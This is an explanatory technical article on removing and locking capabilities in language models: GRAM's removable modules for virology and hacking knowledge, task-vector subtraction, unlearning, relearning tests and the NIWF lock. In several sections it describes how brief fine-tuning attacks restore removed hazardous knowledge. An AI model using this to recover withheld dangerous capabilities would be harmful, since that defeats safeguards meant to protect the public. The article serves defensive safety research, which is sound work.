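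They then tried to remove virology from a model with 700 million weights by routing 20 words, such as "virus" and "RNA", to a small set of neurons in the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons damaged the whole model, raising its prediction error by 1.69 on virology text and 1.94 on general web text. A short round of training on general text repaired most of the general damage. After they tried to restore the virology by training on two examples of it, the error was 0.18 above its original level on virology text but only 0.03 above it on general text. Deleting the neurons did remove the capability, but the model needed repair before it was usable.

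In a follow-up paper, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Igor Shilov and colleagues developed knowledge localization into a method specifically for removing capabilities. They report that regaining the removed knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after RMU, a method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model.

### GRAM, step by step

The most developed version so far is GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a project of the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. GRAM is meant to produce a single model from which an operator can remove a capability such as virology for most customers while keeping it for a vetted laboratory.

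Before training starts, the developer chooses the subjects to separate and adds a small module for each one to every layer. The modules sit beside a much larger core block that handles everything else. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever blocks are switched on:

output = core(x) + m₁ · module₁(x) + m₂ · module₂(x) + …

Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. The training text comes in labeled batches, and each batch's label determines what happens next.

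On a batch of virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. Training always updates the virology module, but it updates the core only with a probability that the developer sets. On a batch of general text, training always updates the core. In a fraction of these batches, the software also switches on a randomly chosen module and trains it, so that the core learns to work both with and without an active module. After training, the operator switches off or deletes the modules that a particular customer should not have.

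Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a short announcement of the work, describes the general weights as frozen while the model learns from virology. But in the experiments, the general weights also learned from some of the special-subject batches, 30% in one experiment and 50% in another, so some of the knowledge went into them by design.

Roland and colleagues chose this compromise because strict separation lowers performance. The separation was cleanest when the core never learned from special-subject text, but the model was then worse at everything, including the special subjects with their modules on. The model performed best when the core always learned from that text, but deleting a module removed much less, and a little further training restored almost all of it. A developer who uses GRAM has to decide how much leakage to accept.

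Deleting a GRAM module is a rollback only in a loose sense. Detaching an adapter restores an earlier model, but GRAM has no earlier version to restore because its core and modules were trained together. At best, deletion produces a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the text, which is why the researchers compare GRAM with data filtering.

### How the experiments measured removal

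Loss is the usual measure of text prediction, and lower is better. But the same reduction in loss takes more training late in a run than early on. Roland and colleagues therefore convert losses into a compute ratio. They train an ordinary model on all the data and record its loss throughout. For any other model, they find the step at which the ordinary model had the same loss and divide it by the total number of steps in the ordinary model's run. If the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps and matched the other model at step 6,000, the ratio is 0.6. A ratio of 1 means that the other model predicts text as well as the fully trained ordinary model.

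A model trained without any virology papers still predicts them fairly well, because it has learned English and other science from the rest of its training data. The ratio for a removed subject therefore won't be near 0, and a ratio of 0.6 does not mean that the model has kept 60% of its virology. The fair comparison is with a model whose developers filtered the subject out. The ratio can also make small differences in loss look large. If loss is proportional to the number of training steps raised to the power −0.1, for instance, a model with a ratio of 0.5 has a loss only about 7% higher than the ordinary model's.

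### Children's stories

In the first experiment, the researchers trained a model with only 26 million weights on 2 million machine-written children's stories covering 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, got their own modules. The researchers compared GRAM with several alternatives. In one, they trained a base model without the four topics and taught each topic to a LoRA adapter afterwards. In another, MaxEnt, they trained an ordinary model on all the topics, then changed its weights to make it as uncertain as possible about the unwanted ones.

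The last column of the table gives the result of an attack. After the removal, the researchers briefly trained each model on 128 passages from the removed topic to see how much of the capability came back.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
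| LoRA on a filtered base | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came within about 0.02 of filtering on every measure and needed one training run instead of five. LoRA removed more, but its model was also worse at general stories. MaxEnt removed the least, and the attack reversed nearly all of that removal, so the knowledge was evidently still in the weights.

One story prompt describes a boy named Samuel who wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. With the alien module on, GRAM continued the story with Samuel meeting a small, glowing alien. With the module off, it wrote a coherent continuation without aliens, in which Samuel looked out and saw tiny robots working in the fields.

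The separation also held, though somewhat less sharply, when the researchers raised the number of topics with modules from 4 to 20. They kept the total amount of special-topic text fixed, so each module had less text to learn from.

### Virology, hacking and nuclear physics

The second experiment was closer to the intended use. The model had 800 million weights and trained on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code each had a module. Lisp, an uncommon programming language, stood in for a company's private code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The four modules together added nearly 200 million weights, but the model uses only the modules that are switched on.

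GRAM again did about as well as filtering on general text, on the subjects kept and on the subjects removed. It also resisted the attack about as well as filtering did, while the attack mostly reversed MaxEnt's removal. This time the attack used roughly half a million tokens from each removed subject. Modules can also be partly on. As the virology module was turned up from 0 to 1, the compute ratio on virology rose steadily to about 0.98, and performance on general text stayed level.

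LoRA on a filtered base performed about as well as GRAM in this experiment, which makes the case for GRAM less clear than the comparison with filtering suggests. A developer could get similar results, for the same total computation, by training an ordinary model without the sensitive subjects and adding each one later in an adapter. In a separate test, Roland and colleagues built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters and got much the same results as with the original design. The results depended on how they trained the removable part, and its internal layout made little difference. They caution that their set-up favours LoRA because the special subjects made up so little of the data. GRAM did better than LoRA when several modules were on at once, which a later section covers, and when labels were missing.

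The researchers also looked at which words became harder to predict after a removal. When they removed nuclear physics, these were words such as "fission" and "scission", while ordinary vocabulary was hardly affected. MaxEnt produced the same pattern, although it had only suppressed the knowledge. The pattern is therefore not enough to show that a capability is gone, and a test needs to include an attempt to bring it back.

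### Larger models

In the third experiment, the researchers trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, using more data for the larger ones. They reported results only for models that kept virology and lost the other three subjects. GRAM, LoRA and filtering gave similar results at every size. Larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subjects, and the attack recovered less.

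Anthropic reads this as a sign that getting around the protection becomes relatively harder and more expensive at larger scale. That is partly because the researchers used the same half a million tokens to attack models of every size. This was more than a fifth of the roughly 2.4 million tokens the smallest model had seen on each special subject, but about 0.2% of the roughly 250 million the largest had seen. An attacker with a fixed supply of text does face a harder job with a bigger model, but one who can collect more text may not. Roland and colleagues say they expect partial recovery even from filtered models if the attacker has much more data or computation.

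The ratios also compare each model with an ordinary model of the same size, and ordinary models improve with scale. Roland and colleagues point out in a post on the work that, in absolute terms, the larger models are still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. So if a model becomes dangerous above some fixed level of hacking knowledge, a large model could still exceed that level after its cybersecurity module is deleted. There is also less evidence for the largest models, because the researchers trained only one model per method at 2 and 5 billion weights. At 5 billion, they also changed how GRAM's updates accumulate, and they attribute an unexpectedly high virology score to that change.

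### When half the labels are missing

All of these results depend on every piece of text being labelled correctly, which no developer can do for a large part of the internet. Roland and colleagues therefore repeated the test on a model with 400 million weights after hiding half of the labels. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabelled text as general text, so the core learned any virology in it. GRAM switched on every module for the unlabelled text and trained them all along with the core.

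With all four subjects removed, GRAM's compute ratio on them was 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. GRAM therefore removed far more than filtering, which is normally the gold standard, though it was slightly worse on general text, at 0.96 against 0.99. The researchers attribute the stronger removal to absorption, but haven't tested this directly. They think the labelled half of the virology text makes the virology module good at virology, and the module then picks up most of what there is to learn from the unlabelled half too. Cloud and colleagues had seen the same pattern in a smaller model trained on children's stories. Routing worked better than filtering as soon as some labels were missing, but again made the rest of the model somewhat worse.

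This is the strongest argument for GRAM over the simpler alternatives, but the test was easier than real life because the researchers chose at random which labels to hide. A real labelling system would make systematic mistakes, such as recognising virology in journal articles but missing it in forum posts or in Russian. The module might then never be trained on correctly labelled examples of the kinds of text the system misses. Roland and colleagues list such errors among the things they want to study next.

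### From a trained network to a product

GRAM is still experimental. Anthropic has not applied it to any of its production models and says it isn't sure it ever will. The experiments measured how well models predict text, which usually correlates with their ability on practical tasks but doesn't test it directly. Nobody has yet shown, for example, that a model with its virology module deleted fails to help with a laboratory protocol.

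The experimental models also had no training after pretraining. A commercial model goes through further stages that teach it to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse some requests. Roland and colleagues don't know whether these stages would strengthen or erode the separation, and how to instruction-tune a GRAM model is an open question. One difficulty is that example answers may draw on several subjects at once. If the core is trained on an answer about vaccines, it may learn some of the virology that pretraining had kept out of it.

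The developer also has to choose the modules before pretraining begins. If a company discovers a year later that its model is dangerously good at something nobody anticipated, it will have no module to delete. The experiments also don't show that a developer could later retrain one module and leave the rest unchanged, as a versioned capability would require, because they tested separation within a single training run, with all the data available from the start.

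A user can also supply what the developer removed. An online discussion titled *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually* raised the concern that an advanced model could work out the missing knowledge or learn it from documents the user pastes into a conversation. One reply was that filtering has the same problem, that this takes the user far more effort, and that a company running the model on its own servers can watch for such documents. The company can't do this once people download the model and run it themselves, although deleting the module before release would at least stop them from switching it back on.

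The most fundamental limit is that some capabilities may not be separable. Much of the biology needed to make a biological weapon is also needed to make a vaccine. If a module holds only the most specialised facts, the core may keep enough general biology to reconstruct them. Putting more biology in the module means that deleting it also removes knowledge the model needs to help with legitimate medicine. Cloud and colleagues hope that routing will allow a better compromise than filtering, but they don't expect it to eliminate the conflict.

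## Removing a capability that was never kept separate

When a model learns a capability in its ordinary weights, the developer has no separate module or adapter to detach. If the last clean snapshot is also missing, or so old that restoring it would lose too much, the developer has to change the current weights to remove that capability and leave the rest. Researchers have tried subtracting a weight difference, editing selected weights, and training the model further to make it worse at the unwanted task. The usual goal is to match the model that the same training would have produced without the unwanted data.

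### Subtracting a weight difference

Fine-tuning on a task changes each weight by some amount. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, called the full list of changes a task vector and showed that subtracting it can weaken a behaviour:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base

θ_new = θ − λτ

Here θ is all the weights of the model the developer wants to edit, and λ sets how much of τ to subtract. Researchers choose λ by trying several values on test data. Subtracting all of τ from the fine-tuned model restores the base model, as a snapshot would. The method is more useful when the behaviour came from pretraining or no earlier snapshot exists. The developer then trains the current model on more of the unwanted material, measures how the weights move, and shifts them the opposite way, as *SEPS* (2025) describes.

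Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, on toxic comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. When they subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model, the share fell to 0.8%, and perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random change of the same size had no effect, so the drop in toxicity depended on the direction of the change.

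Later results are more mixed. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) subtracted the whole toxic task vector from Llama-2-7B. The toxicity score fell from 51.4 to 17.3 on one test but only from 79.1 to 73.1 on another, ToxiGen. The model also got worse at general knowledge (41.7 to 37.8 on MMLU) and reasoning (39.0 to 30.1 on BBH). They argue that training on toxic text also teaches things that other training teaches, so subtraction removes those too. They compared the toxic task vector with those of seven unrelated fine-tuned models and subtracted only the part that was unique to toxicity. This lowered the ToxiGen score to 32.1, with smaller losses on both ability tests.

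Closely related capabilities are harder to separate. In *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025), subtracting what a small model had learned from the first Harry Potter book also made it worse at the second. The effect on a less similar text was smaller.

### When a later update has moved the same weight

The one-weight model from the first section shows another problem. It starts at w = 2, and training on task B raises w to 6, a change of +4. Suppose the developer then trains it on task C, which requires an output of 12 for an input of 3, and therefore w = 4. This training moves w halfway there, from 6 to 5. To undo B, the developer then subtracts 4.

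| Model | w | Output on A (target 2) | Output on C (target 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Trained on B | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Trained on B, then C | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| The same, minus B's change of 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Trained on C only | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The result, w = 1, matches neither the original model nor the model trained on C alone, and it does worse on C than any other model in the table. Training on C had already cut B's change from 4 to 2, so only 2 remained to subtract.

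A smaller λ fixes this when there is only one weight, but with several there may be no λ that works. Suppose B changed two weights by 4 each, and C halved one of the changes but left the other alone. Changes of 2 and 4 remain, and subtracting equal amounts from the two weights cannot remove both.

Sweeney (2026), in *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars*, proves a general version of this for a model that learns private facts and then goes through safety training. If Δ is the change made by learning the facts, the final weights contain approximately JΔ, where J describes how the safety training transforms a small change in its starting point. Plain subtraction removes Δ, which is correct only if JΔ equals Δ, and in the toy model J is ½. Sweeney estimates JΔ by running the safety training once more from a different starting point, and uses the estimate to correct the subtraction. In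 all 60 trials on three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, the corrected subtraction preserved the model's refusals better than plain subtraction and hid the private facts about as well.

But this method needs the snapshot from before the model learned the facts and another run of the safety training. A developer who has both could instead run the safety training from that snapshot and get the target model itself. Sweeney prefers to edit the deployed model because a retrained one would not share every effect of the deployed model's training history. The work is more convincing as an explanation of why subtraction fails than as a way to roll back with less compute.

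An outdated snapshot can still help remove the effects of unwanted data from the current model. In *Revisiting the Past*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) fine-tune an old snapshot on the unwanted data, measure how its weights change, and subtract that change, called a task vector, from the current model. In one test, training Llama-3.1-8B on false statements had cut its accuracy on questions about the subjects of those statements from 64.8% to 44.3%. Subtracting a task vector computed from the current model left accuracy at 44.5%, while using one computed from the snapshot taken just before the false statements raised it to 64.0%. Restoring that snapshot would have worked slightly better, since it was the clean model, so the result with an older snapshot is more informative. A task vector from a snapshot that predated the model's training to follow instructions still raised accuracy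 to 59.4%. On OLMo-2-7B, using a snapshot about 3.5 trillion training tokens older recovered two-thirds of the lost accuracy.

### Editing selected weights

Subtraction changes weights throughout the model. A narrower approach is to look for the weights most responsible for a behaviour and change only those. Damirchi and colleagues compare their results with one such method, Model Surgery. It trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the numbers passing through a layer whether the text is toxic. The probe's own weights give a direction p associated with toxicity. The method then selects the rows of the model's weight matrices that seem most responsible and shifts each one:

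row_new = row + αp

The size and sign of α determine how far the edit pushes the model away from the behaviour. On Llama-2-7B, Model Surgery lowered the ToxiGen score from 79.1 to 39.9 and left the MMLU score at 41.7. This is much better than plain subtraction, but the scores measure only what the edited model writes, so they don't show whether further training would bring the toxicity back.

Researchers cannot easily tell whether an edit has covered all the relevant weights. Cloud and colleagues point to earlier work in which models quickly relearned a concept after researchers had cut out the parts that seemed to hold it. They suggest that the exact part of a network that performs a task may be very hard to identify after training, which is a reason to choose its location beforehand. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) found that erasure methods had left out the token embeddings, the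 lists of numbers that represent each token as it enters the model. Editing these as well reduced the accuracy regained through further training by 31% to 33% on a Llama model and by 16% to 24% on a Gemma model.

### Training a model to forget

The most common approach is unlearning, which trains the model on a forget set of unwanted examples and usually also on a retain set of examples that it should still handle well. Training minimises

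L = L_forget + λL_retain

where L_retain penalises damage to the model's other abilities, and λ sets how much that counts. Methods differ mainly in what they do with the forget set.

| Method | On the forget set | On the retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | Increases the prediction error | Decreases the prediction error |
| MaxEnt | Pushes the probabilities of all possible next tokens towards equality | Decreases the prediction error |
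| RMU | Pushes the numbers inside chosen layers in a random direction | Keeps those numbers close to their original values |

Removing a capability without a retain set can badly damage a model's other abilities. Ilharco and colleagues trained GPT-2 only to get worse at toxic text, a method called gradient ascent. The toxic outputs disappeared, but perplexity on ordinary text rose above 10 billion.

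Even with a retain set, unlearning can damage safety training. Sweeney tried a form of gradient ascent that included terms to protect the model's skills and its refusals. On a scale where 0 is the unedited model and 1 is a model that never learned the private facts, refusal strength scored between −15 and −55 on two Qwen models. A developer who used this method to remove a customer's data could leave the model much more willing to answer requests it should refuse.

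### Gone or only suppressed

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) used brief retraining to test several models and unlearning methods, much as Roland and colleagues tested GRAM. The table shows results for Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights, after a series of requests to unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code. Before unlearning, its accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

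| Method | Forget set: after unlearning | Forget set: after retraining | Retain set: after unlearning | Retain set: after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, 100 requests, small steps | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| Gradient ascent, 100 requests, large steps | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Changes to selected influential weights, 50 requests | 27.8% | 31.5% | 51.4% | 53.5% |

In the first row, the model appeared to have lost nearly everything, but a short round of training restored both the unwanted knowledge and the rest. With larger steps, the unwanted knowledge did not return, but the model was useless. Measuring the model's internal activity could have distinguished the two cases before any retraining, because the activity had moved more than ten times as far from the original with larger steps as in the recoverable case.

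The last row comes closest to what a developer wants, and Xu and colleagues call the forgetting seemingly irreversible. But they retrained that model only on unrelated data, whereas they used the forget set itself for the other two rows. In their main experiments, retraining on as little as a tenth of the forget set restored performance. The method in the last row also left accuracy on the retain set 12 points lower, even after the retraining.

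A model that regains a capability during retraining may have learned it afresh, so the fair comparison, as with GRAM, is with a model that never saw the material. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, made this comparison with models of 100 million weights. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities until its own nearly matched them. When both models then received the same training in Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster, so its weights had kept something useful for Korean that its outputs did not show.

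### Methods that aim for lasting removal

Lee and colleagues also trained a new model, starting from random weights, to copy the outputs of an unlearned one, a process called distillation. The new model picked up the abilities the unlearned model still displayed, but little of what that model had suppressed. In the best cases, it relearned the unwanted skill about as slowly as a model that had never seen the relevant data.

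Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so they developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it:

θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

N is a set of random weights, β sets the noise strength, and α sets how much of the old model to replace. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = β = 1 only random weights remain. The damaged model then learns to copy the unlearned model's outputs. A larger α makes the removal last better but requires more repair.

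At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining takes. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires labels for all of it. Few companies would use most of the computation of a pretraining run to reverse one update. The method makes more sense for a developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one, because unlearning beforehand adds little computation.

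The evidence is weaker on a more realistic task. Lee and colleagues used UNDO on Google's Gemma-2-2B to remove knowledge covered by WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. The removal became more resistant to retraining, but the MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The repair stage used data equal to only 0.015% of the original training text, which the researchers think limited the results.

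Methods that need less compute have slowed relearning but not prevented it. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested Zephyr-7B on the biology part of WMDP, where guessing scores about 25%. After unlearning with a standard method, the model scored 26%, but training on 60 examples raised that to 63%. With a hardened version of the method, the model scored 36% after the same training. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) also reports slower relearning with its own method, but describes recovery as "delayed rather than prevented".

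Making a model resist relearning can also reduce its general ability. In *SAUL* (2026), several methods lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP score to about chance. One of them, designed to resist relearning, left the model with an MMLU score of 41%, compared with about 54% for the others.

### What "reverted" can fairly mean

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, show that methods using only the forget set cannot guarantee a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data. They fine-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion weights on the same four datasets in different orders, then applied the same unlearning procedure to the dataset that had taught refusals. The effect on accuracy in school mathematics varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the training order. For a simplified linear model, they prove that two versions trained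 in different orders move further apart as unlearning continues, so they can't both match the same retrained model. The proof doesn't cover methods that use a retain set. Still, a developer who has tested an unlearning procedure on one version of a model shouldn't assume it will work equally well on a version with a different training history.

Detaching an adapter restores a frozen base exactly, and deleting a GRAM module removes weights that training had set aside for the subject. Subtraction, editing and unlearning do neither, so after using them a developer can fairly describe only the measured behaviour as "reverted". The developer can report how far the model's score fell on a named test, how much the score recovered after a stated amount of retraining, and how much the same retraining would raise the score of a model that never learned the material. If the recovery is close to that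 model's gain, "removed" is a reasonable word, at least for retraining of that kind and amount. Otherwise, "suppressed" is more accurate. The report should also include any losses in other abilities.

Suppression may be enough for a model that runs only on the developer's servers, where users can't retrain the weights. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, calls it the more pragmatic option because complete erasure is hard to guarantee. But the developer's own updates also retrain the model. Xu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which fine-tuning on unrelated data, or storing the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, restored unlearned knowledge. The developer therefore has to repeat the test after every such change.

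## Locking a behaviour while training continues

A lock is meant to stop later training from damaging a capability, whereas snapshots, detachable adapters and unlearning deal with a change after it has happened. The simplest lock is to give each capability its own adapter and never train that adapter again, but then somebody has to choose the right adapter for every request. Chaudhry's Non-Interfering Weight Fields (NIWF) is an attempt to lock capabilities inside one shared system that makes this choice automatically. It follows a series of methods that protect old capabilities less strictly.

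### Penalties, replay and frozen weights

The best-known penalty is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. EWC lets every weight change, but makes it costly to change the ones that mattered most for the old task. While the model trains on task B, training minimises

L = L_B + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

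L_B is the error on task B, θᵢ is the current value of a weight, and θᵢ* is its value at the end of training on task A. Fᵢ estimates how sharply the error on A rises when that weight moves, and λ sets how much the old task counts. Each penalty pulls a weight back towards its old value like a spring, and the spring is stiffer for weights that matter more to task A.

In the two-weight model from the first section, only w affects the output on task A, so F is 2 for w and 0 for v. The penalty therefore leaves v free to change, and training on B ends at w = 2 and v = 8, which gives the correct output on both tasks. Ordinary training missed this solution. If the penalty instead has a strength of 1 on each weight, training stops at w = 4.67 and v = 1.33, and the model gets both tasks wrong, with outputs of 4.67 on A instead of 2 and 10.67 on B instead of 12.

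When both tasks depend on a single weight, EWC can only compromise between them. In the one-weight model, A needs w = 2 and B needs w = 6. With λ = 12, training stops at w = 3, so the output on A is already wrong and the output on B is 6 instead of 12. Störk (2026) argues more generally in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* that a design can eliminate forgetting when tasks use separate parts of a model, but some damage is unavoidable when tasks overlap and require conflicting changes.

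Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on a network that learned ten Atari games in alternating periods. They scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level. With ordinary training, the total stayed below 1 out of 10 because the network forgot each game as it learned the next. With EWC, it learned to play several. Longer sequences of tasks are harder. In *Continual learning with hypernetworks*, von Oswald, Henning and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 100 versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels shuffled differently. The network with EWC retained what it learned but never became very accurate, because the penalties had made it too rigid.

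Another approach is replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the new training data. In *PASs-MoE*, Hou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared replay with EWC and other methods on a model that learned seven tasks in turn, most of which involved answering questions about images.

| Method | Final score on mathematics questions | Points lost since learning them | Final average over seven tasks |
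|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter, trained on every task | 0.0 | 54.4 | 28.2 |
| EWC | 16.8 | 36.2 | 30.2 |
| Replay | 40.6 | 12.6 | 42.1 |
| Pool of adapters with a learned router | 43.0 | 11.5 | 43.4 |
| PASs-MoE | 49.5 | 5.9 | 48.5 |

Replay worked far better than EWC here, but it requires the developer to keep old data, and it protects behaviours only as far as the stored examples represent them. The router in the last two rows decides how much each adapter contributes to each input. PASs-MoE bases that decision on how strongly the input activates each adapter, and penalises changes to the adapter weights that earlier tasks used most. The model still loses some of what it learned.

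A developer can also reserve some of a network's weights for each task and freeze them when training on that task ends, like w in the two-weight model. Freezing guarantees that the reserved weights stay exactly the same, which a penalty does not. But the network then needs a way to identify which task it is doing. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that such methods work best in large networks and usually need more storage as the number of tasks grows.

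Von Oswald and colleagues' own method is the closest forerunner of Chaudhry's lock. They train a second network, called a hypernetwork, that generates the working model's weights from a short list of numbers identifying the task. In the one-weight model, a hypernetwork could generate w = 2 for task A and w = 6 for task B, so the tasks would no longer conflict. To protect A during later training, they penalise any change in the weights that the hypernetwork generates for A. If it still generates 2, the model behaves exactly as before on every input for A, including inputs that nobody stored. In a test on one set of image categories followed by several others, this almost eliminated forgetting.

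### How Non-Interfering Weight Fields works

Chaudhry freezes all of Mistral-7B's weights and gives each of its 32 layers a bank of 16 adapter bases, which are small LoRA-style adapters of rank 8. The banks have 323 million weights in total, all of them trainable.

When a piece of text arrives, the system runs it through the model twice. After the first pass, a small network converts the result into a coordinate, a list of 64 numbers meant to describe what kind of task this is. A second small network, the weight field, takes the coordinate and returns a selection weight for each of the 16 bases in each layer. The system keeps the eight bases with the largest selection weights and ignores the rest. In the second pass, each layer adds the contributions of those eight to its normal output:

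output = Wx + s₁ · base₁(x) + s₂ · base₂(x) + … + s₈ · base₈(x)

Each s is a selection weight. The formula leaves out a fixed constant that multiplies all the bases. The system uses the same eight bases for the whole text, because choosing them separately for every token would take about 500 times as much memory. The extra pass makes the system slower than the plain model, which Chaudhry lists as a limitation.

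After training on task A, the developer commits it in three steps.

1. The developer collects the coordinates of A's examples and fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to them. In two dimensions this would look like an oval cloud of points.
2. They draw a boundary around the cloud that contains 95% of the coordinates. Everything inside it is the committed region.
3. They draw 256 random points from the fitted distribution, rejecting any outside the boundary, and record the field's output at each one. These points are the anchors.

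The record contains 32 × 16 = 512 selection weights for each anchor, or about 131,000 numbers in all, and takes up 524 kilobytes. A commit doesn't include a copy of the adapter bank, which would take up 1.29 gigabytes.

During training on task B, the lock loss penalises changes at the anchors. In essence it is

L_lock = (1/256) Σᵢ ‖F(zᵢ) − Sᵢ‖²

where zᵢ is an anchor, F(zᵢ) is what the field returns there now, and Sᵢ is what it returned at the commit. If every output matches the record, the lock loss is zero. Training minimises the error on B plus 5 times the lock loss. It also includes a separation loss, with a weight of 0.01, that pushes the coordinates of B's examples away from A's region.

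### The two-task experiment

Chaudhry tested the system on the same two rounds of training that caused the forgetting described in the first section, and committed the general instructions before training on code. The table shows perplexities (lower is better).

| Method | General instructions, before training on code | General instructions, after training on code | Change | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
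| Full fine-tuning | 3.85 | 7.14 | +85.5% | 4.12 |
| One LoRA adapter, trained on both | 4.21 | 5.89 | +39.9% | 4.48 |
| EWC | 4.21 | 5.12 | +21.6% | 4.55 |
| Two separate LoRA adapters | 4.21 | 4.21 | 0% | 4.55 |
| NIWF | 4.35 | 4.35 | 0% | 4.62 |

NIWF showed no measured forgetting. When Chaudhry removed the lock loss, perplexity on general instructions rose by 30.6%. Removing only the separation loss raised it by 0.2%, so the lock loss prevented most of the forgetting.

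Two separate adapters also showed no forgetting, and they did slightly better than NIWF on both tasks with about 13 million weights instead of 323 million. NIWF's advantage is that nobody has to specify which adapter to use. But general instructions and programming tasks are fairly easy to tell apart, so this experiment does not test automatic selection very hard.

Some of the paper's results are inconsistent. It reports a general-instruction perplexity of 2.49 on the validation examples, which the model had not trained on, but the results table gives 4.35. For code, a chart of training perplexity ends at about 2.6, while the table gives 4.62. Chaudhry doesn't explain the difference. The table may use other examples or count tokens differently, in which case its comparisons between methods could still be sound. But 4.35 is 75% higher than 2.49, a larger gap than the 39.9% of forgetting that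 the lock is supposed to prevent. Another chart shows forgetting as tasks accumulate, although Chaudhry says the experiments covered only two tasks.

The zero is also rounded. A perplexity reported as 4.35 both times could have changed by up to about 0.2%, which is as large as the forgetting Chaudhry found without the separation loss. A change that small would hardly matter in use, but because the rounded figures can't rule it out, they don't establish exact preservation.

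### A lock that leaks

Chaudhry calls the lock a structural guarantee against forgetting, and writes that the constraint at the anchors has zero tolerance and isn't a weighted penalty. But the training settings give the lock loss a weight of 5, which makes it a weighted penalty. A penalty allows some movement whenever that movement lowers the error on the new task by more than it raises the penalty. Suppose that changing one selection weight by d lowers the error on B by 0.1d and adds 5d² to the penalty. The total is lowest at d = 0.01, so training moves the selection weight by that much. A small shift can also change which bases the system uses. If the eighth-largest selection weight is 0.051 and the ninth is 0.050, a shift of 0.002 can swap them.

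Even an infinitely strong penalty would leave a serious gap, because the lock loss covers only the selection weights. Chaudhry says the bases are constrained too, but they don't appear in the formula. Suppose a layer uses two bases for an old instruction, with selection weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If the first base contributes 2 to the output and the second contributes −1, the result is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.8. If training on code then changes the first base's contribution to 3, the result becomes 1.4. The lock loss is still zero because the field still returns 0.6 and 0.4.

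The table adds two other ways in which the output can change while the lock loss stays at zero.

| What later training changed | Selection weights | Contributions of the bases | Output | Lock loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 and 0.4 | 2 and −1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| The first base | 0.6 and 0.4 | 3 and −1 | 1.4 | 0 |
| The coordinate that the input receives | 0.3 and 0.7 | 2 and −1 | −0.1 | 0 |
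| The field, but only between anchors | 0.85 and 0.15 | 2 and −1 | 1.55 | 0 |

The field in Chaudhry's NIWF produces only the proportions in which to mix the bases, so even with its output fixed, the result changes if the bases change. Von Oswald and colleagues' hypernetwork instead generates the working model's weights, so fixing its output for a task fixes the whole calculation.

### When the bases happen to stay the same

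The lock can still work if the two tasks use different bases. Training on B should not then change the bases that A uses, so freezing the selection weights is enough. This probably explains most of Chaudhry's result. Charts in the paper show the two tasks activating largely different bases. If the tasks had shared many bases, freezing the selection weights alone would probably not have kept perplexity so steady.

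But the system does nothing to make tasks use different bases. The separation loss keeps the tasks' coordinates apart, but the field can still return the same bases for two distant coordinates. Chaudhry presents sharing as an advantage, since related tasks could use the same bases and save space, but the lock is weakest for those tasks. If a company locked its model's medical advice and then trained it on nutrition, the two tasks would probably share many bases.

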